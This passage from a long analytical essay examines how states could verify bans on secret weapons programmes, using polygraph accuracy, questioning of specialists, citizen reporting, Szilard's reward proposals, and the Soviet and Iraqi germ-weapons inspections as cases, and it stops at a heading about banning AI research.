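The shift from 12 to 4 per cent is probably too large for programmes on the Soviet scale, because officials could hardly hide them from the person who approves the budget. It is more realistic for a project of a few dozen people, especially where a body like the Special Group, which stood between American presidents and covert operations, already decides what the leader hears.

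Examiners could recover some of the lost value by asking the leader whether he suspects that a programme exists, whether he has ever turned down a briefing on the subject, and whether he has told anyone to keep such things from him. A wilfully ignorant leader could not truthfully answer no to all three. If 6 of the 16 points for hidden programmes belong to leaders who chose not to know, truthful answers of no would rule those out too, and the chance of a programme would fall to 10 ÷ 90, or about 11 per cent. But no question to the leader can expose a programme if his officials have deceived him so well that he suspects nothing.

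How thoroughly a leader has searched for a hidden programme matters more than how sincerely he denies having one. Suppose, using the original figures, that before his test he sent outsiders to search his own laboratories, and that they had a three-in-four chance of finding any hidden programme. If they had found one, he would have had to admit it or lie, and the machine would have caught the lie. When he truthfully says that they found nothing, only 2 of the 8 points for a hidden programme remain, and the chance of a programme drops to 2 ÷ 82, or about 2 per cent. Even after states adapt, the figure is only about 5 per cent. These numbers are as invented as the others, but they suggest that other governments should ask a leader who denies having a programme how he knows.

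### Looking for violations in people

A state that doubts whether another state's leader has been told the truth can question the people who would do the prohibited work. Lewis Bohn first suggested this in a RAND memorandum in January 1956. His later paper, *Psychological inspection* (1960), describes a system that would look for violations "in people, not in places". Inspectors would question people at various levels who might know of a breach. He meant this to supplement searches of factories and test sites, and he thought it promising because it could apply to almost any activity an agreement might limit.

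Orlansky describes how inspectors might use questioning in the Soviet Union. Most of the scientists, officers and politicians who would know about troop movements, nuclear tests or new weapons were identifiable, so a treaty could let inspectors regularly question some of them, probably chosen at random. If the answers suggested a violation, inspectors would ask to visit a particular place. Questioning could let them make fewer visits without losing confidence, and learn about plans and inventions that had not yet left any physical trace.

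The physicist Bernard Feld made a similar case in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. He thought that searches and audits were inadequate for finding weapons hidden before an agreement began and research that might lead to a major breakthrough. He wrote that either a nation or "an influential group within the nation" might have put material aside. The estimates he had heard for the Soviet Union ranged from enough material for about fifty large thermonuclear bombs to enough for about five hundred.

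Questioning specialists has a clear advantage over questioning the leader, because officials can hide a programme from one person far more easily than from the people whose skills they need. How well it works depends mainly on how many people know. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant specialists, 200 of whom know of a violation, and inspectors question 100 specialists at random. Each person picked has a 2 per cent chance of knowing. The chance that none of the 100 knows is about 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, so inspectors have an 87 per cent chance of reaching at least one person who does. If only 10 specialists know, that chance is under 10 per cent, and inspectors would have to question about 1,850 people to raise it to 87 per cent.

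They could also pick another 100 people every year. If 10 people knew the secret throughout, the chance of reaching at least one of them within ten years would be about 63 per cent. That might worry someone planning a long project, but it would not help much against a project that needed only two or three years.

If everyone questioned told the truth, or if inspectors could always recognise a lie, foreign governments would learn more from a sample that turned up nothing than from the leader's own perfect test, at least when many people would have to know. Suppose the chance of a programme is again 20 per cent at the start. If any programme would involve 200 of the specialists, a clean sample of 100 lowers the chance to about 3 per cent, compared with 9 per cent after the leader's denial. If it would involve only 10, a clean sample lowers the chance to about 18 per cent, which is hardly worth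 the trouble. Unfortunately, officials can also hide a programme from their leader most easily when only 10 people know about it, so random questioning and the leader's word are both weakest for small programmes.

The calculation also assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of specialists. A cheating state could recruit people before they appeared on any list. Feld's article in Daedalus proposes a census of scientists, which would show when a significant number of them left peacetime work. He saw that it would miss those who had gone straight from university into a secret laboratory, so he also wanted universities' records of advanced students. If the state in the example kept 100 of its 200 informed people off the list, the chance of reaching one of the others would fall from 87 to about 64 per cent. Feld also pointed out that statisticians knew how to sample a factory's output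 but had hardly studied how to sample people who might be trying to evade them.

Even a well-chosen specialist may not know of any violation. Many employees of the Soviet germ-weapons programme thought their work was defensive and could have sincerely denied violating the treaty. Inspectors would have done better to ask them what they grew, in what quantities and who collected it, and then judge for themselves whether it was a weapon.

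There was also little reason to expect Moscow to agree. Orlansky found no evidence that Soviet leaders would like this kind of inspection any better than searches, which they had resisted for years. Around the time the Soviet Union tried the pilot Gary Powers, a senior Soviet judge called lie detectors "loathesome to our legal ideals". Western governments would have had objections too. Feld suggested research on lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis as aids to questioning, but added that constitutions and the rules of civilised conduct would restrict their use.

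### How accurate lie detection is

Most of these proposals relied on the polygraph, which records physical responses such as breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner has to infer lies from these recordings, but people's bodies also react to fear, anger and embarrassment.

In 1962 nobody knew how often polygraph examiners were right. Orlansky reports that the Defense Department had carried out about 200,000 examinations in ten years without collecting the data to show whether they worked. Examiners were confident anyway. In a survey in the early 1950s, 83 per cent of them rated the polygraph highly valid for recording physical reactions, compared with 63 per cent of psychologists who had used it or watched it in use. Orlansky thought arms control might need less accuracy than a criminal trial, because a court has to decide whether one person is guilty, while inspectors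 would only be looking for leads and could wait until several people's answers suggested the same thing.

The best-known review since then is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its panel compared 52 sets of laboratory results and found that examiners did clearly better than chance. None of the people tested had special training. The panel measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The review plots the results beside curves for accuracy values of 0.81 and 0.91.

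Those figures sound high, but they allow a great many false alarms when few of the people tested are lying. Examiners have to decide how suspicious a recording must look before they fail somebody. Suppose that they set the limit so as to catch 80 per cent of liars, and that scores follow ordinary bell curves. With an index of 0.91, they would wrongly fail about 15 per cent of truthful people, and with 0.81 about 34 per cent. If they tested all 10,000 specialists in the earlier example, the results would look like this:

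| Accuracy index | People who know | Of these, how many fail | Truthful people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 200 | 160 | About 1,430 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 8 | About 1,460 |
| 0.81 | 200 | 160 | About 3,380 |
| 0.81 | 10 | 8 | About 3,440 |

Even in the most favourable row, about nine-tenths of those who fail are truthful. In the least favourable, inspectors would have to investigate more than 400 people for each one who knew anything.

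A random sample of 100 has the same problem on a smaller scale. With the better index, about 15 of the 100 would fail if the country had no programme, and about 16 if 200 of the 10,000 specialists knew of one. Chance alone could easily move the number by three or four either way, so inspectors could not tell the two situations apart by counting failures. This weakens Orlansky's argument that leads become significant when several people produce them, because several people would fail even if there were no programme. The argument is stronger if he meant the content of what they said, since three scientists who separately mention the same locked building give inspectors a place to search.

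Inspectors could retest everyone who failed, but that would help only if the errors were random. According to the review, some truthful people fail because they are highly anxious about the test, and they would probably be anxious the second time too. The panel also thought that the polygraph might be more accurate in criminal investigations than in screening employees. An investigator can ask about a particular theft, whereas an examiner screening staff has to ask something general, such as whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, and examiner and employee may both be unsure what would count as a truthful answer. Questions about a prohibited programme that may not exist would be closer to screening.

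Examiners have argued that laboratory studies understate the test's accuracy, because volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose. The panel agreed that the consequences of lying in these studies almost never resemble the real ones, but it found no convincing theory or clear evidence that real stakes make the test more accurate. A scientist who could go to prison for telling the truth, or a leader who could lose his office, has far more at stake than the volunteers did.

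Newer research has not removed these doubts. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a small study from 2026, tested people who either had or lacked knowledge of a crime. Polygraph examiners correctly classified 15 of 17 innocent people and 15 of 17 guilty ones, or 88 per cent of each group. They had first excluded five of the 39 examinations because they thought the people had interfered with the recordings. If those five count as unresolved, the examiners were right in 30 of 39 cases, or 77 per cent. With two errors among only 17 innocent people, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 36 per cent.

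The examiners in that study used a concealed information test, which is closer to what Bohn had in mind than an ordinary lie-detector test. According to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, the method checks whether somebody remembers a particular detail of a crime, such as which item a thief took from a shop, rather than directly trying to detect lying. An inspector who believed a town contained a secret plant could in principle show a scientist its name along with four others and see whether the scientist reacted most strongly to it. A scientist who knew nothing would do so by luck one time in five. With four such questions on different details, he would react most strongly to the right answer on all four less than once in 500 tries.

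This test can show whether a leader knows of a programme only if the inspectors already know the details and the leader has not heard them from anyone else. After James Baker handed Shevardnadze a paper in May 1990 on what the United States knew about Soviet germ weapons, Gorbachev could have recognised the names of sites that his own officials had never mentioned to him. An accusation detailed enough to be useful would spoil the test, so the test would work better before a foreign government complained, though a leader is unlikely to agree to it then.

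Two other difficulties are particularly serious when polygraphs are used internationally. Gerard wanted technicians from an opposing country to run the tests, but according to *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, examiners can let their political, regional and religious biases affect their judgement. Software that scores the recordings is meant to reduce this bias, but it can only learn from cases in which somebody independently established the truth, and there are hardly any for secret weapons programmes. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, a reply to defenders of polygraph screening, similarly argues that a senior examiner who reviews a colleague's work can agree or disagree with it but cannot show that it was wrong unless the facts are known. If inspectors decided that a scientist was lying about a laboratory that nobody ever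 found, they would never learn whether they were right.

Realistic error rates also affect the leader's test. If the original figures of 80, 12 and 8 per cent hold, and the polygraph catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly fails 15 per cent of truthful people, the chance of a programme is about 12 per cent when the leader passes. A perfect polygraph would lower it to 9 per cent. The difference is small because most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that a programme exists without his knowledge. If he fails, the chance of a programme rises to just under half. But he is still more likely than not to have been telling the truth, and any government would find it hard to accuse another country's leader of lying on that basis.

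### Reporting by citizens

Another group of proposals from the same years would have relied on people who knew something to come forward, so that inspectors didn't have to find the right people to question. Melman called this "inspection by the people". A disarmament treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would broadcast regularly to explain what to look for. People could write to it by ordinary post, and inspectors would keep posting test letters from all over the country to check that nobody was intercepting the mail. Anyone who reported a violation would automatically have the inspectorate's protection, perhaps including help to move abroad.

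In opinion polls commissioned for Melman's study, people in six countries said whether they would report somebody who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons in their own country. The share who said yes ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan, with 80 per cent in the United States and 73 per cent in West Germany. Scientists and engineers supported the polls' proposals more strongly than the public did. Melman accepted that fewer people would act than said they would, but thought even half as many would be a massive obstacle to cheating.

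The record of real secrets suggests that the poll figures should be discounted much more heavily. A Soviet programme of at least 25,000 people produced one defector in 16 years, far fewer than half of those who knew. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because a Soviet scientist had no legal duty to report, no safe address to write to and a good chance of prison if he tried. The polls covered only non-communist countries, and Melman doubted that inspectors could get much help from the Soviet public unless political life there became freer. Still, it is easy to tell a pollster that one would report a stranger. Somebody who knows of a secret laboratory probably works there, and would be reporting his friends and himself.

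The physicist Leo Szilard tried to address what informants stood to lose by coming forward. He thought the Soviet government could hide almost any number of bombs from foreign inspectors. In *On Disarmament*, which he submitted to a meeting of the Pugwash movement of scientists, Szilard (1961) proposed that the American president speak to the nation on television and radio after signing a disarmament treaty. The president would admit that violations might occur and attribute them to "over-zealous" subordinate agencies that had misunderstood the country's interests. He would call it a patriotic duty to report them to an international commission. The first person to disclose a major violation would receive a million dollars tax-free and could take the money and his family abroad.

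Szilard's speech set out a plan for preventing involuntary defection more than 25 years before Putnam's article. It would also give foreign governments better evidence than a plain promise. A president who knew of a secret stockpile would be foolish to offer a fortune to anyone who exposed it, so the offer suggests that he is sincere. If he is sincere but unaware of a stockpile, the reward makes him more likely to find out. Szilard does not discuss one obvious drawback, which is that a president who did plan to cheat would have an excuse ready, because he had already told the world to blame any violation on his subordinates.

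The value of the offer depends on whether citizens believe it. Szilard discussed the idea with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, in October 1960, and came away convinced that Moscow would seriously consider letting its citizens report violations. He was less sure that Moscow could make them willing to report. Szilard thought that if Khrushchev had announced that some agency might be hiding bombs against his orders, people would have been puzzled, because they would have found it hard to believe that any agency would dare disobey him. A Soviet leader could therefore have made the same offer with little risk, so foreign governments would have learned less from it.

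Szilard saw a problem in America as well. If nobody was hiding anything, people would search for years, find nothing and lose interest. He proposed to keep them alert with a game in which the government would appoint committees of three to seven people, and each would hide a real bomb or rocket. To keep it hidden, the members could lie, cheat and make threats, and they would receive a bonus equal to their salary for every year they succeeded. Each committee would leave a sealed envelope describing its hiding place with the international commission, along with other envelopes containing only blank paper. Citizens who found a bomb would get a substantial reward.

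From time to time, other countries would open perhaps fifty of the remaining envelopes at random. Suppose 1,000 envelopes are left and 5 of the 50 contain a description. Then about 100 bombs are still hidden. If citizens have already found 300, they have found about three-quarters of the total, and other countries can estimate how long an illegal bomb would probably stay hidden. Szilard argued that the government could hide an illegal bomb no better than it hid those in the game. If a citizen found a bomb for which there was no envelope, the government would have to explain it.

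This is an ingenious way to let other governments measure how often the method works, which is also a problem for lie detection. But the estimate may be too optimistic. Reporting a bomb in the game wins a prize and embarrasses nobody, whereas reporting an illegal one exposes the person's country, and perhaps his employer, to serious trouble. The people hiding an illegal bomb might also be more committed than a committee working for a bonus. The game also suits objects better than research. A scientist who finds a crate in a disused mine can be fairly sure that somebody is hiding something, but if he finds an unusual experiment in the laboratory next door, he would first have to work out whether the treaty forbids it.

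## Inspections and reporting channels that do not rely on the leader

A reward for informants, like the one Szilard proposed, works only if somebody recognises a violation and dares to report it. Inspectors can look for violations themselves, and may find a weapons plant that officials have hidden from their leader. But the officials who mislead the leader usually also run the sites, so they can try to mislead the inspectors too.

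### The visits of January 1991

In 1990 Gorbachev responded to British and American pressure by inviting experts from both countries to visit Biopreparat's institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all of these visits and the later ones, recalls in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the invitation came without conditions. The governments then had to agree on what counted as a site, which sites to visit and for how long, and even which vaccinations the visitors needed. By late 1990 Soviet officials also expected return visits. The long negotiations gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

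The visitors chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well, including his old one in Leningrad, and went to them in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs, claiming that quarantine rules forbade entry. At Vector, technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that the milling machines ground salt and that the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects.

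Kelly believes the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about these sites, but they produced no "smoking gun". Without Pasechnik, the visitors would have had much less reason to doubt the story about salt. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side, confirmed after he defected that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

The visits do not clearly show what inspectors can do when a leader is honest but uninformed, because Gorbachev may have helped to mislead the visitors. According to Smithson, the Politburo approved a plan to show foreigners only facilities that staff had scrubbed beforehand, and Gorbachev said in a separate document that weapons work should resume after the visitors left. Smithson relies partly on Alibek for this account. The separate document may be the May 1990 decree, whose last paragraph ordered Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready.

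Still, the disagreement at Vector shows that a leader who did want the truth might have started by having the technicians questioned alone. Foreign visitors could not send the senior officials out of the room, but Gorbachev could have sent somebody with that authority.

The return visits were meant to reassure, but they gave officials in Moscow material for misleading their new leader. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites and saw derelict bunkers and weapons-filling lines from before Nixon's ban. Soviet officials then claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability. Smithson reports that military leaders in Moscow asked Alibek and other senior scientists for reports that would help persuade Yeltsin to keep the programme and conceal it.

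### The arrangement of 1992

Russia admitted in September 1992 that it had violated the BWC until that March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992). In a joint statement with Britain and the United States, it agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The three governments left military sites to a working group. An American spokesman, in a statement reproduced by FAS, said these visits would include "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping", but they never happened.

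Yeltsin also ordered his own inquiry into the Leningrad institute after Britain and the United States passed on new information from a defector. A commission of senior Russian academics met for four days in November 1992, with American and British observers. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the commission watched. The commission then concluded that nothing improper was going on. The superficial inquiry and the continuing work at the institute frustrated the observers.

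If Yeltsin wanted to know the truth, the academics were the wrong people to find it. Kelly does not explain why they were so passive, but several institutes of the Academy of Sciences had worked for the weapons programme, so senior academics may have had colleagues to protect.

British and American teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, in principle on 24 hours' notice. One was a return to Obolensk. The three new sites, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, still showed signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But the Russians defined a site by who legally owned it. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other suspect organisations shared the same location, and the visitors could enter their buildings only by giving up visits elsewhere. A ministry could therefore have hidden a laboratory by registering it under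 another name.

The teams sent their reports, which are still classified, to Washington and London and gave none to their Russian hosts. Western governments may have told Yeltsin privately what their experts had found, and Kelly thinks the process as a whole encouraged him to admit the Soviet violations. But Yeltsin had no inspection report to compare with what his generals told him. Inspectors who want to help a deceived leader need a way to reach him without going through the ministry they are inspecting.

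The arrangement stalled for several reasons. Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes, but Russia's account fell well short of what they expected. Russian negotiators wanted to limit each visit to two days. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let Russian teams into two of its American sites only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The three governments could not agree on access to military sites or to sites in other countries. The last communication was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

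Russia's refusal to open its military institutes did the most damage, because Biopreparat was only the civilian part of the programme. But Western governments had other business with Yeltsin that seemed more likely to succeed, and Smithson thinks they never applied enough pressure. Kelly regretted that they had so easily accepted reciprocal visits, which turned their investigation of Russia into a negotiated exchange between equals.

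### How inspectors exposed Iraq's programme

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had far stronger powers in Iraq. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm, Iraq had no right to inspect anyone in return, and sanctions would continue until the inspectors were satisfied. Iraq at first denied ever having had an offensive germ-weapons programme. Smithson reports that in the late summer of 1991, Iraq's weapons scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed anything.

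To get round this silence, the inspectors tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance for equipment and growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. A material balance compares what a country has acquired with what it still has and what it can show it has used. Iraq had imported 39 tons of growth media in the health ministry's name, in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, according to the Middle East Policy Council. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* says the inspectors found 22 tonnes and about 20 were missing, which implies a total of about 42. By either source's figures, at least 17 tonnes were missing.

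Iraq said that hospitals had used the missing media to diagnose diseases. But *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* recounts that the types and quantities were wrong for that purpose, and that the documents Iraq produced to support its story were forged. The equipment at Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south of Baghdad, also did not fit the plant's supposed purpose of making animal feed. American and allied planners had not recognised Al Hakam as a germ-weapons plant before the war, and their aircraft had not bombed it.

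Inspectors also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, according to a United Nations report reproduced by FAS. Few are likely to have wanted to confess after the threats of 1991, but the interviews probably helped because inspectors could compare the answers with each other and with the import figures. The interviews and inspections led UNSCOM to conclude that Iraq's declarations on biology were "fundamentally wrong", as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the Iraq war.

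In March 1995 at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift the trade sanctions on Iraq, but the evidence about growth media convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme. The United Nations (1995) recorded that Iraq then offered to clear up the biological questions, but only once the commission had agreed that every other subject was closed. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing germ agents in bulk but did not admit putting them into weapons, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. The Security Council held its regular review of sanctions ten days later. Aita (1995), in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions*, reported that the admission had apparently led the Council to postpone considering an end to the oil embargo.

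The last evidence came after Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995, when the inspectors obtained what the United Nations calls "an extensive cache of documents". Iraq then admitted that it had also filled weapons, which Smithson totals at 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Kamal's defection did not prompt Iraq's first admission, which came weeks before he left, but without it the inspectors might have waited much longer for the second.

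Saddam ordered Iraq's germ weapons programme, but counting the growth media would have worked just as well if his officials had hidden the programme from him, because foreign suppliers had their own sales records, which nobody in Baghdad could alter. A deceived leader could have found the discrepancy even more easily than the inspectors did. The weapons scientists had bought the growth media in the health ministry's name, so he could have asked his health minister whether the hospitals had ever received 39 tons of it.

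Counting has two serious limits. First, it can miss small quantities. A gap of 17 tonnes in 39 is hard to explain away, but if inspectors could account for hospital use only to within 5 per cent of the total, a gap of less than about two tonnes might mean nothing. A few grams of toxin in a freezer would not show up in the count. Second, it needs two reliable sets of figures. In 1999 UNSCOM reported that it still could not draw up a full balance for Iraq's germ weapons, because it could not verify either how much Iraq had made or how much it had destroyed.

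### Challenge inspections

UNSCOM's powers depended on Iraq's defeat, but the CWC is meant to give its members similar powers in peacetime. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council of the treaty's inspectorate can block a request, but only within 12 hours and only if three-quarters of its members consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and the inspectors watch the exits in the meantime. It can also limit what they see inside, which is called "managed access", for example by covering equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

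No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of inspections under 33 arms-control treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives one reason, which is that states do not use this right when a great power protects the suspect. There are probably other reasons. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because staff used the 108 hours to hide evidence, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. The suspect can also respond with its own challenge, much as Moscow demanded return visits in 1990.

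A foreign government that believes a leader is honest but deceived by his officials has another reason to avoid a public accusation, which would embarrass the one person in that country who might help. He would also probably defend officials he still trusted. The British and American governments kept their complaint to Gorbachev secret partly because they feared weakening him. A challenge inspection would be very useful against a hidden programme, since the leader could order his officials to cooperate, but governments friendly to him may be the least willing to request one.

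A leader could avoid this problem by inviting the inspectors himself. Nobody would have to accuse him, and he could give the inspectors wider access than the treaty requires. However, he would risk having his earlier denials proved false if they found a violation.

### Access and military secrets

Governments that have nothing to hide about a banned weapon may still refuse inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley (2026) summarises in *Proving the Negative*, argue that a state needs to see inside a rival's facilities to judge whether the rival is complying, but that what it sees may also help it in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without exposing too much of the other. They think such a level often does not exist, and that this is why arms control is rare.

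In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so fewer visits meant more doubt, but each extra visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, or on some other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

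Germ weapons make the trade-off worse. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare them with missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count without anyone going inside. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or anthrax, and only somebody standing next to it can hope to tell which, but that person will also see the company's other processes. Pfizer's objections to the Russian visitors fit this argument well, although the company was protecting commercial rather than military secrets.

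Managed access is the usual compromise, but Kelly thought it failed in Russia because it needs a great deal of cooperation. Visitors became more suspicious when they saw a locked door and heard an implausible explanation for it, though a host may lock a door either to protect legitimate secrets or to hide a weapons line.

Coe and Vaynman treat a state as a single actor that knows what its secrets are worth. A leader whose officials are deceiving him does not know this. He has to ask them how much damage foreign inspectors could do, and those who are hiding a programme have a strong reason to exaggerate. Wouter Basson opposed an independent audit of Project Coast on security grounds, and his committee accepted that reason. A state may therefore refuse inspections because its leader believes they would expose vital secrets, even though they would expose only the programme his officials are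 hiding from him.

The leader's own inspectors largely avoid the trade-off because they work for him rather than a rival. They can enter military institutes where no foreigner would be allowed. But other governments can't see what they found and may doubt that they looked. A leader could reduce this doubt by letting foreign experts observe how his inspectors choose sites and question staff, or check a few of their results. Foreign observers were present at Yeltsin's 1992 inquiry and could at least see that it was done poorly.

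### Verification of the BWC in 2026

An expert group known as VEREX began studying measures in March 1992 that might show whether a state was making or keeping biological agents without justification. From 1995, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have made some checks compulsory, but the attempt failed when the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Kelly adds that the American drug industry's anger over the Pfizer visits contributed to the decision.

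*Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes the alternatives that President George W. Bush proposed that November. They included national laws making it a crime to do what the BWC forbids, rules on access to dangerous germs, a code of conduct for scientists, and international investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Supporters of the protocol complained that these measures did little for verification. The complaint is fair for a government that cheats on purpose, since it would be enforcing the laws against itself. The laws would be more useful where a government intends to comply but some of its scientists do not.

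In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). The administration had taken no further action by early December, when Fluegel wrote, but Fluegel still thought the speech was politically important because the United States had resisted binding verification for decades. In August 2026 Daley noted that the BWC still lacked a standing verification regime.

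Experts disagree about how much AI could help, but Fluegel found none who thought it could fill the gap alone. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and other public sources for signs of a secret programme. The search would not depend on what the leader knew, and he could run it on his own country. But a weapons laboratory can stop publishing. Sergei Popov, a former Soviet weapons scientist, took it as a bad sign that his old colleagues later published only a few poor papers. Software could detect the same pattern, but it could not determine whether the cause was secrecy or a shortage of money. Smithson argues that even if an AI system succeeded, inspections would still be needed to provide concrete evidence.

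International inspectorates also need help deciding where to look. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret work, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and settle the question. Experience in Iraq suggests that inspectors should help intelligence agencies too. American analysts at first objected when UNSCOM's findings contradicted their reading of aerial photographs. They became more accurate once inspectors who had visited the sites went through the photographs with them.

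### Helping a leader who wants to know

A leader who doubts his own officials can act without a treaty, starting with a written order that reaches every laboratory and describes the banned work in physical terms. Many Soviet scientists believed that their work was defensive, so a ban on "offensive" research would not have stopped them. An order to stop milling dried plague bacteria and to dismantle any chamber for testing explosive germ weapons would have been much harder to misunderstand. Each laboratory head could sign to confirm that he had read the order and list what his laboratory held. If he lied on the list, he could not blame an unclear instruction.

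An outsider should check a sample of these lists, preferably chosen at random. Even fairly light checks can matter. If inspectors visit a random tenth of the laboratories each year, a director who plans to hide something for ten years has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The inspectors still have to look in the right place, such as a particular freezer, so they need technical knowledge and the authority to look anywhere.

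Cutting funding is a cruder tool. Yeltsin cut the programme's budget severely, and by September 1992 Russia claimed to have halved the staff of its military biological programmes. A leader can cut funding without understanding the science, and a large programme cannot survive long without money. But cuts also harm vaccine research, and officials who control the remaining money may spend it on the work they most want to protect.

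Criminal law can give a junior scientist a reason to refuse an order and a prosecutor a reason to investigate, but it can also discourage people from confessing. Suppose an official is hiding a banned stock and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be found and he will go to prison for ten years. His expected sentence is one year. If he would get three years for confessing, he does better to stay quiet. Doubling both sentences would not change his mind, because he would then be comparing an expected two years with six.

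An amnesty encourages confession by removing almost all the punishment for it, while better inspections raise the expected punishment for hiding. If the chance of discovery rose from 10 to 40 per cent, his expected penalty for hiding the stock would be four years, more than the three for confessing. Real officials also care about their reputations, colleagues and careers, so an amnesty would not persuade all of them. It also needs a firm deadline, because people who expect another amnesty can wait for it.

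But an amnesty should not leave the same people in charge. Kelly was troubled that many directors who had run the illegal work at Biopreparat were still in their posts in 2002. He thought this cast doubt on Russia's commitment to ending the programme. A leader can promise not to prosecute such directors and still move them to jobs where they no longer control laboratories or what gets reported about the work there.

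The leader also needs to hear from people who have nothing to confess but know what others are doing. The Soviet programme probably had many such people. Smithson interviewed scientists who objected to the work but felt they could not leave, and she tells of one who vomited within minutes of learning its real purpose. They had nobody safe to tell, whereas a protected reporting line would let such a person write directly to the leader's office or to an independent inspector, with a guarantee against dismissal or prosecution for revealing secrets.

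The line could reveal a violation even if each person is unlikely to use it. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 87 per cent. If only 12 know, it is about 11 per cent in one year and 45 per cent over five. These figures are invented, and the people in a small group may be too loyal to each other to report anything. The 1 per cent rate is also 2,500 times the annual rate at which Grimes assumed people leak secrets, although reporting to one's own leader ought to be much easier than defecting or going to a newspaper.

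Asking for reports once may not be enough. The CIA's 1973 order to report questionable activities did not uncover the toxin in Nathan Gordon's vault. Gordon had persuaded himself that keeping it was allowed, so he had little reason to report it. Asking everyone who ran a storeroom whether it contained any substance on a list would have left less to their judgement.

All of these measures depend on the leader wanting to know whether a prohibited programme exists. A leader who ordered the programme has no reason to adopt them sincerely, and one who prefers not to know will avoid any measure that puts the answer in writing. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and reasoning so far.

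| Method | Leader ordered the programme | Leader learned of it and let it run | Leader avoids hearing of it | Officials deceive the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits agreed in advance | Weak, because the state can prepare the sites | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, because he has a motive to refuse them | Fair, if the visitors can report to him directly |
| Challenge inspection | Good if another state dares to ask, though he will obstruct it | Good, and he may stop the work once exposed | Good, because a finding ends his ignorance | Very good if he orders officials to cooperate |
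| Material accounts | Good for large programmes, poor for small ones | Good for large programmes, poor for small ones | Good for large programmes, if outsiders do the counting | Very good for large programmes, because he can open every ministry's books |
| Interviews with staff | Weak if the state threatens them | Weak to fair, depending on who protects the programme | Fair, if he leaves the inspectors alone | Good if he guarantees their safety |
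| Defectors and foreign intelligence | Good, but a matter of luck | Good, and may persuade him to act | Fair, because he may ignore what he hears | Good, if foreign governments tell him |
| Written orders and inventories | Useless, because he can have them falsified | Poor, because he has no wish to enforce them | Poor, because he will keep them vague | Good, even for small stocks |
| Criminal law with an amnesty | Useless while he controls the prosecutors | Poor, unless the courts are independent | Fair, if prosecutors can act without him | Good, especially alongside inspections |
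| Protected reporting | Useless at home, but possible if the line leads abroad | Poor, for the same reason | Fair, if reports also go to somebody else | Good when many people know, uncertain when few do |

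## What this means for a ban on AI research

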